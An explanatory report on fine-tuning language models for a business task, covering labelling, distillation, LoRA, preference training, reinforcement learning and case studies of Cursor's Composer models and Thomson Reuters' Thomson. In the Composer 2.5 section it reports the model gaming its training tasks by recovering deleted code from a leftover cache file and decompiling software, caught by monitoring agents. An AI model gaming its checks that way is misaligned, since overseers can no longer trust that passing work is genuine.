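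Random mistakes in the training labels do less harm than consistent ones, because a model can average them out. If one clerk always files overdue returns under "charged twice", the model will learn a mixture of that clerk's rule and everyone else's. Once the clerks agree closely, the firm could have one person label each training message and double-check only a sample, which would buy about twice as many examples for the same money. Either way, the clerks, like the experts who check an automatic judge, shouldn't see a model's answer before giving their own. The owner of Lucca's inbox saw the model's answers first, which Lucca counts as a limitation.

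Rare categories need separate attention. Lucca's training set had only 7 commercial offers and 8 spam emails, and the word-count classifier never predicted either category. The fine-tuned models found some of the spam, but not reliably. Lucca suggests at least 15 examples per category. If injury reports make up 0.3% of the kitchen firm's messages, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about six, and the firm would need about 5,000 messages to get 15.

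The firm could instead have a general model search the archive for likely injury reports and give those to the clerks. But this would make injury reports more common in the training data than in ordinary traffic, and a model learns how often each category occurs as well as how to recognise it. In OpenAI's example, if 60% of the training answers are refusals when only 5% should be, the model will refuse far too often. The firm should add enough rare cases for the model to learn from, then count its false alarms on ordinary traffic.

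Duplicates make a training set look bigger than it is. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran experiments on four customers' datasets for Baseten, a company that sells AI infrastructure. Training on 5,000 new examples instead of making a second pass over the same 5,000 improved the score on unseen examples in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. The score is the negative logarithm that training tries to reduce, so a 16% improvement does not mean 16% fewer mistakes. Training on a copied complaint is in effect a second pass over the original, so the firm should count only distinct messages as n.

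Tripling the training data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples improved the score by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task. The gains were similar for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights.

Email threads are an easily missed source of leakage between training and test data, because replies often quote earlier messages. Lucca kept each thread entirely in the training set or the test set, and kept threads whole when drawing the smaller training sets.

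### What goes into each example

OpenAI recommends including the instructions from the best prompt in every training example, especially when there are fewer than 100. Fine-tuning makes shorter prompts possible, but training without the instructions may require more labelled examples, because the model has to learn the task from the answers alone.

When example answers are long, much of the training can go to the wrong words. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) found that citations took up 81% of the training signal in a set of housing law questions and the answers only 5%, because ordinary training counts every token equally. Giving answers, citations and surrounding prose equal weight raised one model's score on the facts it had trained on from 0.65 to 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. Ignoring the citations taught the answers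 just as well but ruined the model's ability to pick the right citation. The kitchen firm needn't worry about this when sorting messages, because category names are so short. If it trains a model to draft replies, it could leave the standard greeting and sign-off out of the examples and have ordinary software add them.

The examples don't have to cover everything the firm sells. In the study of customer needs, 600 examples from four product categories worked as well as 600 from all ten. That may not hold for the firm's 40 message categories, because each has its own definition.

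Customer messages also contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. Lucca had the inbox owner's written consent, deleted the emails from rented computers after each run and did not release the trained adapters, because adapters can memorise the text. The kitchen firm should remove personal details before labelling and check that its privacy notice covers training. Some of the public datasets that Šuppa and Kopčan used also restrict redistribution, so the researchers planned to release row numbers and scripts for rebuilding the data instead of the text.

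### Data written by stronger models

Ng notes that a large model can write the training data for a small one, which is a simple form of distillation. The cheapest version has the large model label real messages. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) labelled 11,451 tweets this way for less than $0.70, including a trial of three candidate models. Having clerks label the same number would cost over $5,700 at the kitchen firm's rates.

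With 1,497 examples of each kind, models trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than models trained on machine labels. Using all 11,451 machine labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

A likely reason is that the small model copies the large one's consistent mistakes, and more examples only repeat them. If the kitchen firm's prompted general model labels every overdue refund in the training set "refund in progress", the trained model will learn to do the same. If the general model also labels the test set, that mistake will be scored as correct, so people should label the test set instead.

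For longer outputs, people who make training data usually filter what the large model writes. At Baseten, O'Neill and colleagues had a model draft an answer, which an automatic evaluator graded, explaining any failure. The draft was then revised until it passed. Their customers helped build the evaluators. Problems that an evaluator doesn't check for can remain in the data, so a person should review a sample.

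Stephen and Jha built an entire training set with models in May 2026, using one neuroscience textbook. As Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, describe it, the work went in stages:

1. An open-weight model read the book in pieces of about 300 tokens and extracted facts in a fixed form, such as "substantia nigra produces dopamine".
2. Two models from other makers checked each fact, and the researchers kept it only if both accepted it. This removed 1,843 of the first 8,000.
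3. A small specialised model proposed further links between the facts, which had to pass the same check. The total came to 19,755.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned single facts and chains of two into about 44,000 multiple-choice questions with worked reasoning.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on about 39,000 of the questions and used the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning. They tested it on 3,000 new questions that each required chaining three to five facts. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 78.1% to 87.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 89.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger general model, got 84.8%. After both stages, the small model's lead averaged 4.8 points and grew from 3.8 on three-fact questions to 5.8 on five-fact ones.

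The comparison gives the small model an advantage, because the test questions came from the same collection of facts as its training questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had no adaptation, not even the relevant textbook pages in its prompt. Models also did all the checking, so a mistake that both checkers accepted would appear in both the training and test questions. The result is still a good sign for a firm with one authoritative manual. Each fact appeared in nearly four questions on average, which fits the earlier evidence that models retain facts better when training presents them in several forms.

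Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

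A private model that sorts complaints about kettles doesn't look much like a competitor to OpenAI, but the firm should have a lawyer read OpenAI's current terms before it starts, because the answer depends on their wording, which can change. Alternatively, it can write the labels with an open-weight model that has a permissive licence, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which is released under Apache 2.0. Either way, it should record which model wrote each label, so that it can remove those examples and retrain if it loses the right to use them.

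## Training methods, from small adapters to continued pretraining

With its messages labelled, the kitchen firm has to choose how to train on them. It could train a small adapter on one rented GPU. At the other extreme, the publisher Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million turning an open-weight model into one for legal work. Training methods differ in price, in how much of the model they change and in the errors they correct:

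| Method | Training data | Errors it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Inputs with correct answers | Wrong categories, misapplied conventions, wrong format |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Answers that are acceptable but poorly judged, for example in tone or emphasis |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with a way to score each attempt | Long tasks that go wrong somewhere along the way |
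| Continued pretraining | A very large body of specialist text | Unfamiliarity with a whole field or code base |

Adapters are not in the table because they only limit how many weights the training changes. A firm can use them with any of these methods, though they suit some better than others.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Each example in supervised fine-tuning pairs an input with the answer the model should give. The score to reduce, known as the loss, is

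L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is the input, T is the number of tokens in the correct answer and yₜ is the t-th of those tokens. This is the negative logarithm from the kettle example, averaged over every token of the answer. Each token's probability depends on the input and the correct tokens before it.

Suppose "late refund" is two tokens, and the model gives "late" a probability of 0.5 and then "refund" a probability of 0.8. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.46. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

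During this training, the program always supplies the correct earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else, so the model never practises recovering from its own mistakes. This hardly matters when the output is a two-word category, but it can matter a great deal for a coding agent, because one bad step early in a long task may lead to a situation that no example covered.

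The loss also treats the example answer as the only right one. This suits order numbers, fixed formats and the kitchen firm's categories, but it suits drafted replies less well because many different replies might be acceptable.

### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Most of those weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones, B and A:

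new matrix = W + (α/r) × BA.

The rank r sets the smaller dimension of A and B, and α is a fixed number that scales the change. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, so together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original. A reduces the 4,096 numbers entering the matrix to 16, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

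LoRA assumes that the change a task requires is simple enough for a low-rank update to the model's weights to capture, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains.

Adapters mainly save memory. A typical training program stores several extra numbers for every weight it changes, and with an adapter it stores these for only about 1% of the weights. The fixed weights can also be stored less precisely. A variant called QLoRA keeps them at 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, so 65 billion weights take up about 33 gigabytes instead of 130. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that this allows fine-tuning a model of that size on a single GPU.

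Adapters usually perform slightly worse than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons. Across more than 100 tasks on a small Google model, LoRA scored an average of 1.96 points lower than full fine-tuning. Some early studies reported no gap, but they chose the best version of each model using the same data on which they reported results. When researchers used separate data to choose the best version and repeated each run 10 to 20 times, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

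A gap of that size would cost the kitchen firm $3,500 to $9,500 a month, since each point of accuracy is worth $5,000. If an adapter on a small model works, the firm should also try fully fine-tuning the same model, which adds little to the bill for a model with a few billion weights.

LoRA's results depend on its settings too. On one model with 7 billion weights, LoRA matched full fine-tuning with adapters on every linear layer (every layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights), but fell short with adapters on only two of the matrices in each attention layer. LoRA is also more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, so a disappointing first run may only mean that the learning rate was wrong.

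Adapters do worst at absorbing large amounts of new text. On Llama 2 7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning in both continued pretraining and instruction training. Raising the rank to 256 matched full fine-tuning for instruction training but not for continued pretraining. Adapters do surprisingly well in reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites results there that are comparable to full training even at very low ranks.

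### Teaching a small model when to ask

In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) trained LoRA adapters for IBM's small Granite models to ask for missing information when a user's question is unclear. The model receives a conversation, sometimes with retrieved documents, and either marks the user's last question as clear or writes a clarifying question. For example, if the assistant has just described two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card", the model should ask which one.

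The dataset has 3,892 conversations. The last question is ambiguous in 1,071 of them and plainly clear in 2,000. In the other 821 it only looks ambiguous, as when a user asks about "their" capabilities just after the assistant has explained what bots are. The researchers got these by having a large model write questions that were meant to be ambiguous, checking them by hand, and keeping the ones that turned out to be clear.

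They trained on 3,509 conversations with one GPU and adapters of rank 32, and tested on the other 383. The table gives the percentage that each model sorted correctly into clear and ambiguous:

| Model | Ambiguous | Plainly clear | Only looks ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, 3 billion weights, prompted | 26.9 | 88.0 | 55.7 | 64.8 |
| The same model with an adapter | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
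| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 90.4 | 72.5 | 58.2 | 74.4 |
| The same model with an adapter | 76.9 | 98.5 | 86.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 73.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification on more than half of the questions that only looked ambiguous. GPT-4o missed more than half of the ambiguous ones. The small model with an adapter avoided both faults. Its clarifying questions also listed 86% of the options the user might have meant, compared with 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though each figure covers only the ambiguous questions that model had spotted.

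When the researchers removed the examples that only looked ambiguous from the training data of Granite 4.0 Micro, another small model in the family, its accuracy on such questions dropped from 87.3% to 35.4% because it asked for clarification on most of them. The kitchen firm should likewise include near misses in its training data, such as messages that mention a refund but belong under "charged twice".

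The comparison probably overstates the advantage of training, because all the prompted models received the same instructions, which included no worked examples and weren't adapted to each model. The instructions didn't explain, for instance, that "Which one has the best battery life?" counts as clear because it compares everything under discussion. A few such examples in the prompt might have narrowed the gap considerably.

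The training and test conversations also came from the same process. The adapter got every test conversation with documents right, perhaps partly because the researchers built these by adding a new last question to an existing conversation. But the skill carried over to banking and telecoms, which were not in the training data. Granite 4.0 Micro with its adapter scored 92.6% on banking and 90.2% on telecoms, against 92.4% on the original test.

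### Training on preferences

Preference training uses people's choices between a model's outputs. If the kitchen firm also has a model draft replies, the model might write two accurate drafts about the late refund, one that opens with the date the money will arrive and one that opens with a paragraph of policy. A clerk can pick the better draft in seconds, even if writing the ideal reply would take ten minutes.

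A common version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each draft, the program works out how much more or less probable it has become since training began, as an average logarithm per token. Call this the gain. The loss is

−ln σ(β × (gain of the better draft − gain of the worse one)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss shrinks as the gap widens. Before training, both gains are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 5 and training raises the better draft's gain to 0.1 and lowers the worse one's to −0.1, the loss falls to 0.31.

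Because only the gap between the two answers' probabilities counts, both answers can become less probable as long as the worse one drops faster. In *Thomson*, their technical report on Thomson Reuters' model, Chen, Parker and colleagues countered this by adding the supervised loss on the better answer. They weighted this loss heavily where the answer or format had to be exact, and lightly or not at all where many answers were acceptable.

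Preferences are useful for teaching judgement that is hard to write down. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) gives an example from contract review. In most commercial agreements, lawyers fight over the indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses. In a confidentiality agreement it hardly ever matters, and a model that flags it urgently wastes the lawyer's attention. Thomson Reuters had qualified lawyers spend thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers, each time for a particular client, jurisdiction and stage of the work.

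### Reinforcement learning with a grader

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task and a grader scores them. The grader may be code that runs a test, or another model applying a list of criteria. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

If four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so training reinforces the last two and discourages the first two. If all four score 0.5, the model learns nothing from that task.

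Chen and colleagues also divide each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group, so that tasks with widely spread scores don't dominate training. Cursor chose not to do this for its coding model, Composer 2. If three attempts score 1 and the fourth scores 0.99 because of a trivial difference in style, dividing penalises the fourth by 1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.

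Model graders may also give the same answer different scores on different days. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had a grader score the same answers repeatedly, and they rejected setups in which this variation hid real differences between answers. A consistent grader can still be wrong, so they also compared graders with legal experts.

How the grader combines its criteria also affects what the model learns. For legal drafting and reasoning, their judge marks four to six criteria from 1 to 7 and takes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n marks. Marks of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3, so fluent writing does less to make up for one serious weakness.

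*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common practice of teaching a model the basics from examples with supervised fine-tuning, then improving it with reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning is worthwhile when software can check the end result but nobody can write out every step, as in fixing a bug or researching a legal question. It would add little to the kitchen firm's sorting, because each message has one right category and supervised fine-tuning shows the model that category directly. With reinforcement learning, the model would learn only whether its guess was right.

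### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, but every token of a document counts as the answer. This lets a firm train on an archive that nobody has turned into questions. The method is suited to a model that has not learned a whole body of material, such as C3 AI's programming system. It would be wasteful and unreliable for a single changed policy.

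Continued pretraining takes a lot of text. Thomson Reuters used 200 billion tokens, selected from more than 19 trillion. About a third came from the company's own documents, a third was machine-written material based on those documents, and a third was general text to maintain the model's other abilities. In one example of the machine-written material, software turned a dense court opinion about prison transfers into a short lesson with headings, legal questions and answers.

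Training a model this heavily on one field weakens its other abilities. Chen and colleagues first tried gentler training, with adapters, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each preserved more of the model's general ability but taught it correspondingly less about law. After the later training stages, none of these models was better than one that had skipped continued pretraining.

What worked was to train hard and then average the new weights with the old ones:

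merged weights = m × new weights + (1 − m) × old weights.

They tried values of m from 0.1 to 1. The best results came from long training at a high learning rate, followed by a merge that kept much of the old model. After the later stages, these merged models did better on both legal and general tests than the model without continued pretraining.

### Choosing the base model

A specialised base model may not be the best starting point for a specialised task. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a science model with a trillion weights, trained on general and scientific data together. The laboratory compared it with Biology-Instruction, a smaller model specialised in biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. Both models trained on the same biological data, although the laboratory reworded it more fluently for its own model.

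The larger model averaged 52.5 across 21 tasks, against 39.2 for the specialist, and won 17 of them. Nearly half of its total lead came from two tasks. It scored 78.1 against 2.6 at predicting how brightly a protein glows, and 72.7 against 19.8 at identifying what an enzyme does. Its average lead on the other 19 was about 8 points. The specialist clearly won some tasks, such as sorting RNA molecules into families, where it scored 63.1 against 34.5.

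Size alone was not enough, since GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored between 10 and 12 on the same biology benchmark without training on its data. So the data mattered most, and the stronger base model made better use of it. The comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the rewording or the rest of Intern-S1-Pro's training, and the laboratory was testing its own model. Science models also don't always beat general ones, as earlier Intern models trailed them on the test of reading spectra and microscope images.

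In the Granite experiment, a model with 3 billion weights reached 96.6%, while a larger base model, GPT-OSS-20B, reached 90.1% with the same training data. The small model evidently had enough capacity for this narrow decision.

A firm therefore has to test candidates, but ordinary benchmark scores may mislead it. When Cursor chose a base for Composer 2, it deliberately ignored tests of coding agents, because the reinforcement learning to come would change those abilities drastically. It tested what would be harder to add later:

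| Open-weight model | Questions about software libraries (% right) | Error in tracking edits to a file | Loss on Cursor's own code (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2 | 86 | 13.8 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2 | 92 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9 | 66 | 11.8 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. DeepSeek had the lowest figures in both, but Cursor chose Kimi because it had good results overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

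The kitchen firm can take the simpler approach of training adapters on three or four small open-weight models and comparing them on the same test set. Its 2,000 messages are enough for this. It should leave out any model whose licence forbids commercial use or that won't run on the GPU it has budgeted for.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Composer 2 is one of the best-documented cases of a company specialising a very large model. Its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

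Cursor began with continued pretraining on a mixture of mostly code. It used most of the computing on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 256,000 so that the model could handle large projects, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The loss on Cursor's private code, which the company used as a check, fell steadily throughout.

A lower loss on code doesn't guarantee a better coding agent, so Cursor tested whether the two are linked on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion weights. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same supervised training and reinforcement learning. Copies with a lower loss after supervised training scored higher during reinforcement learning. Three copies of one model are limited evidence, but the result supports the idea that pretraining on specialist text makes later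 training more productive.

Cursor then ran reinforcement learning in a copy of its own product. Each attempt ran on a separate virtual computer with the same tools that customers' models use, including search, file editing and a terminal. The score depended on whether the code worked, was concise and followed good engineering practice. Cursor never used the same task twice and gave the model harder tasks as it improved.

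The company also wanted quick answers to easy requests, so it subtracted a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. An extra step therefore adds much more to the penalty during a simple fix than late in a long one.

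During training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning into code comments, or to use only the terminal. Cursor watched for such problems and sometimes added new rewards to correct them.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
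| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Cursor reported these figures, except for Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from a public leaderboard. Training raised the base model's score by 25 points on CursorBench, a test made from the company's own work, and by 9 and 14 points on the public tests. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and measured from that score, training would have produced almost no gain on that test.

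Part of the CursorBench gain probably came from practice with Cursor's tools, which the base model had never used. Cursor's customers still benefit, because they use the model with those tools, but the gain is weaker evidence of how Composer 2 would perform elsewhere.

### What Composer 2.5 changed

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor trained from the same Kimi K2.5 base. One change addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a single attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and one score at the end makes it hard to tell which step was wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on successfully, the mistake hardly affects the score.

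Cursor goes back to the faulty step and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Cursor then trains the model towards those probabilities without the hint. This is a form of distillation in which the stronger model is the same model with the hint.

The kitchen firm could apply this idea to drafted replies, where the hint would be the line of policy that a draft missed. This would suit a stable convention better than a refund promise that may change next month.

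Cursor also used 25 times as many machine-made tasks as it had for Composer 2. For some of them, a model deletes a feature from a working program with many tests. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it succeeded.

Composer 2.5 found ways to cheat during training. In one task it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered the outline of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct the interface of another company's software. Cursor found these cases with AI agents that monitored the process. Rewarding such cheating teaches a model to search for leftovers, so a firm that uses reinforcement learning has to read a sample of high-scoring attempts as well as failures.

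Cursor announced at the same time that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Cursor had done well with an open-weight base model but still wanted a stronger one.

### Thomson Reuters' Thomson

Thomson Reuters owns the legal research service Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, and it employs about 1,500 lawyers who write and edit legal material. Its model, Thomson, started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. A joint laboratory with Imperial College London first changed how that model answered politically contested questions, using a direct edit to the weights and some preference training. This took about 210 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. The main training used far more:

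| Stage | Purpose | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining and merging | Learn from law, tax and news archives | 36,300 |
| Preference training, two rounds | Restore general skills, then practise research steps | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on single steps | Improve drafting, citations and summaries | 15,400 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole research tasks | Plan, search and write a full report | 35,100 |

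The GPU-hours are calculated from the GPU counts and running times that Chen and colleagues report. Preference training took about 1% of the total, while reinforcement learning took more than half, partly because the judge models needed 32 GPUs of their own. The researchers left out a separate round of supervised fine-tuning because it damaged the model's other abilities too quickly.

The reinforcement learning rewarded claims that were supported by their cited sources. Software checked that each cited case existed. A judge then compared every claim with its source, giving 1 if the source supported it, 0.5 for partial support, 0.1 if the claim had no citation and 0 if the source contradicted it. During the first round of reinforcement learning on a smaller version of the model, the share of claims directly supported by their sources rose from 47% to 65%. The share with no citation fell from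 13% to about 1%, since adding a citation easily gains points. The share of contradicted claims stayed about the same.

The results, out of 100, compare Thomson with its base and two general models:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (base) | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 77.2 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| Harvey legal agent test | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
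| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 | 91.0 |

The largest legal gain is on the Harvey test, in which a model uses tools to carry out legal assignments. The developers ran all of these tests themselves, and some are private tests that the company built.

The overall average covers 24 tests, and the jump in political neutrality accounts for about a third of Thomson's gain. Without that test, the base averages 74.0, Thomson 77.7 and Opus 4.8 79.3. Thomson Reuters publishes news, so it has good reason to care about neutrality, but a law firm might give it less weight.

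Thomson's legal average is practically the same as Opus 4.8's and only 0.3 points above that of GLM-5.2, a general model released in June 2026, two months before Thomson. The training therefore raised a model that Chen and colleagues rate as roughly level with the November 2025 frontier to the level of general models in summer 2026. Opus 4.8 has since had successors.

Thomson Reuters also ran a blind comparison in which experts rated more than 3,000 conversations. The experts preferred Thomson in 54% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33%, and rated the rest as ties. Thomson had access to the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the open web. The result is encouraging for the product but doesn't separate the effect of training from that of better documents.

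The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, at about $5 per GPU-hour. The whole effort cost about $40 million, including staff, computing, legal experts and outside partners. Most of that went on research, software and experiments that the company can reuse, over a period much longer than the three months it spent on this model. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the next version should cost much less, but a company starting from nothing shouldn't base its budget on the final run alone.

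For that money, Thomson Reuters got a model that it can run at cost, change when it likes and keep training on its own archive. Kardos-Nyheim says the company has used less than a tenth of its content in continued pretraining so far, and has changed the underlying model many times as better open-weight ones came out.

Smaller firms can build on Thomson Reuters's work, because the company released the weights of a 35-billion-parameter version of its model. This version averages 75.2 on the legal tests, against 72.7 for the Qwen model it is based on. A law firm that wants to train an adapter could consider it as a base model and test whether the 2.5-point gain holds on the firm's own documents.

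## What training can damage and how to check

Training that improves a model on one task can make it worse at others. Thomson Reuters' legal model gained 5.5 points on the company's overall average, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. A firm that tests only the target task will miss such a loss. A trained model can also become overconfident, refuse fewer harmful requests or learn to exploit flaws in its grading.

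### How a narrow task causes forgetting

The weights that help a model sort a complaint also help it read French and follow instructions about format, so adjusting them for one task changes the others too. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* (2026) expresses the ideal goal of fine-tuning as making this sum as small as possible:

loss on the new task + loss on general text.

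Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the new task, because a firm rarely has the general text that the model's maker trained it on. The loss therefore includes no penalty for getting worse at other tasks.

The damage can be large. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from, and found that scores on general abilities had fallen by 33.2 points on average. Sixteen were popular maths and coding models that other people had published. The researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description, which cut the average error from 35.3 to 16.4. The table shows some of what the models lost, as percentages:

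| Models | Ability | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Recognising that a message isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |
| Nutrition | Answering a non-English message in its own language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Maths | Following instructions about format | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Coding | Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |

One nutrition model answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. Much of this damage looks like a fixed habit, since every training example asked for nutrients in English. The kitchen firm's sorting model could similarly file "hello" under one of the 40 categories. The firm can prevent this by including greetings, spam and stray text in the training data, labelled as fitting no category.

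Forgetting can also affect closely related work. When Heimann and Jacob trained a model on housing law from some jurisdictions, its accuracy at picking the right citation rose from 58% to 99% in those jurisdictions but fell from 75% to 58% in the ones they had left out. A firm that trains a model on its British customers' messages should therefore also test it on its Irish customers' messages.

Classification tasks seem to do less damage. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 42,000 examples of a cyber-harm classification task, with a single token as each answer. Its instruction-following score went from 85.4 to 85.6, and its score on a broad knowledge exam went from 59.5 to 59.6. The researchers used only a few tasks and mostly one model family, but their set-up is close to the kitchen firm's.

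### Why smaller steps do less harm

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (ICLR 2026) that earlier studies overstated the harm from fine-tuning because they used high learning rates, which change the model's weights more at each step.

They fine-tuned three models with 3 or 4 billion weights on about 10,000 worked medical calculations, such as working out a patient's stroke-risk score from a short note. They then tested general ability with instruction-following, school maths and programming tests. The higher learning rate was five times the lower one. The table gives average scores out of 100:

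| Training method | Medical task, lower rate | General tests, lower rate | Medical task, higher rate | General tests, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA adapter | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Less weight on hard tokens | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the higher learning rate raised the medical task score by 2.4 points but lowered the general test score by 31. The adapter row is probably a poor guide, because adapters usually need much higher learning rates than these to learn a task at all.

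The explanation that Lin and colleagues offer is an upper limit on the damage:

damage to general ability ≤ k₁ × Δ + k₂ × Δ² × λ.

Here Δ is the improvement on the new task, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. For the same improvement, smaller steps shrink the term that contains λ but not the k₁ × Δ term, so a low learning rate can't guarantee that nothing is lost.

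Both constants depend mainly on hard tokens, which are tokens in the correct answer that the model gives a low probability. A correct token with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, over 40 times the loss at a probability of 0.9, and changes the weights much more. Most tokens in the medical data were easy, and the hard ones were often specialist details, such as a conversion factor in a drug calculation.

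By the same theory, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of hard tokens in a typical example, so four times as many hard tokens would halve it. A label-only answer has few tokens of any kind, which may be why the 42,000 classification examples did no measurable harm. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second dataset, about matching products to shoppers' searches, where the highest safe learning rate was higher for labels alone than for labels with written reasoning.

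The last row of the table shows a method the researchers based on this idea. It multiplies each token's loss by a weight that is smaller for less probable tokens, so these tokens count for little at first and for more as the model learns them. At the higher learning rate, it prevented a loss of 12 points in general ability but scored 1.7 points lower on the medical task.

The study didn't cover larger models, and it gives no rule for choosing a learning rate. Its results also seem to conflict with Thomson Reuters' experience, in which the more gently the model was trained, the less law it learned. The amount of new material may explain the difference. A model can learn a calculation from 10,000 examples in small steps, but absorbing 200 billion tokens of legal text is a bigger change. The kitchen firm can train at three learning rates and compare both kinds of score, since each run costs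 very little compared with the engineers' time.

### Losses inside Thomson's average

Thomson's model also got worse outside coding. Its factuality score fell from 76.2 to 73.7, and a safety score called robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting. Large gains elsewhere, such as a rise from 53.0 to 75.3 on long documents, raised the average.

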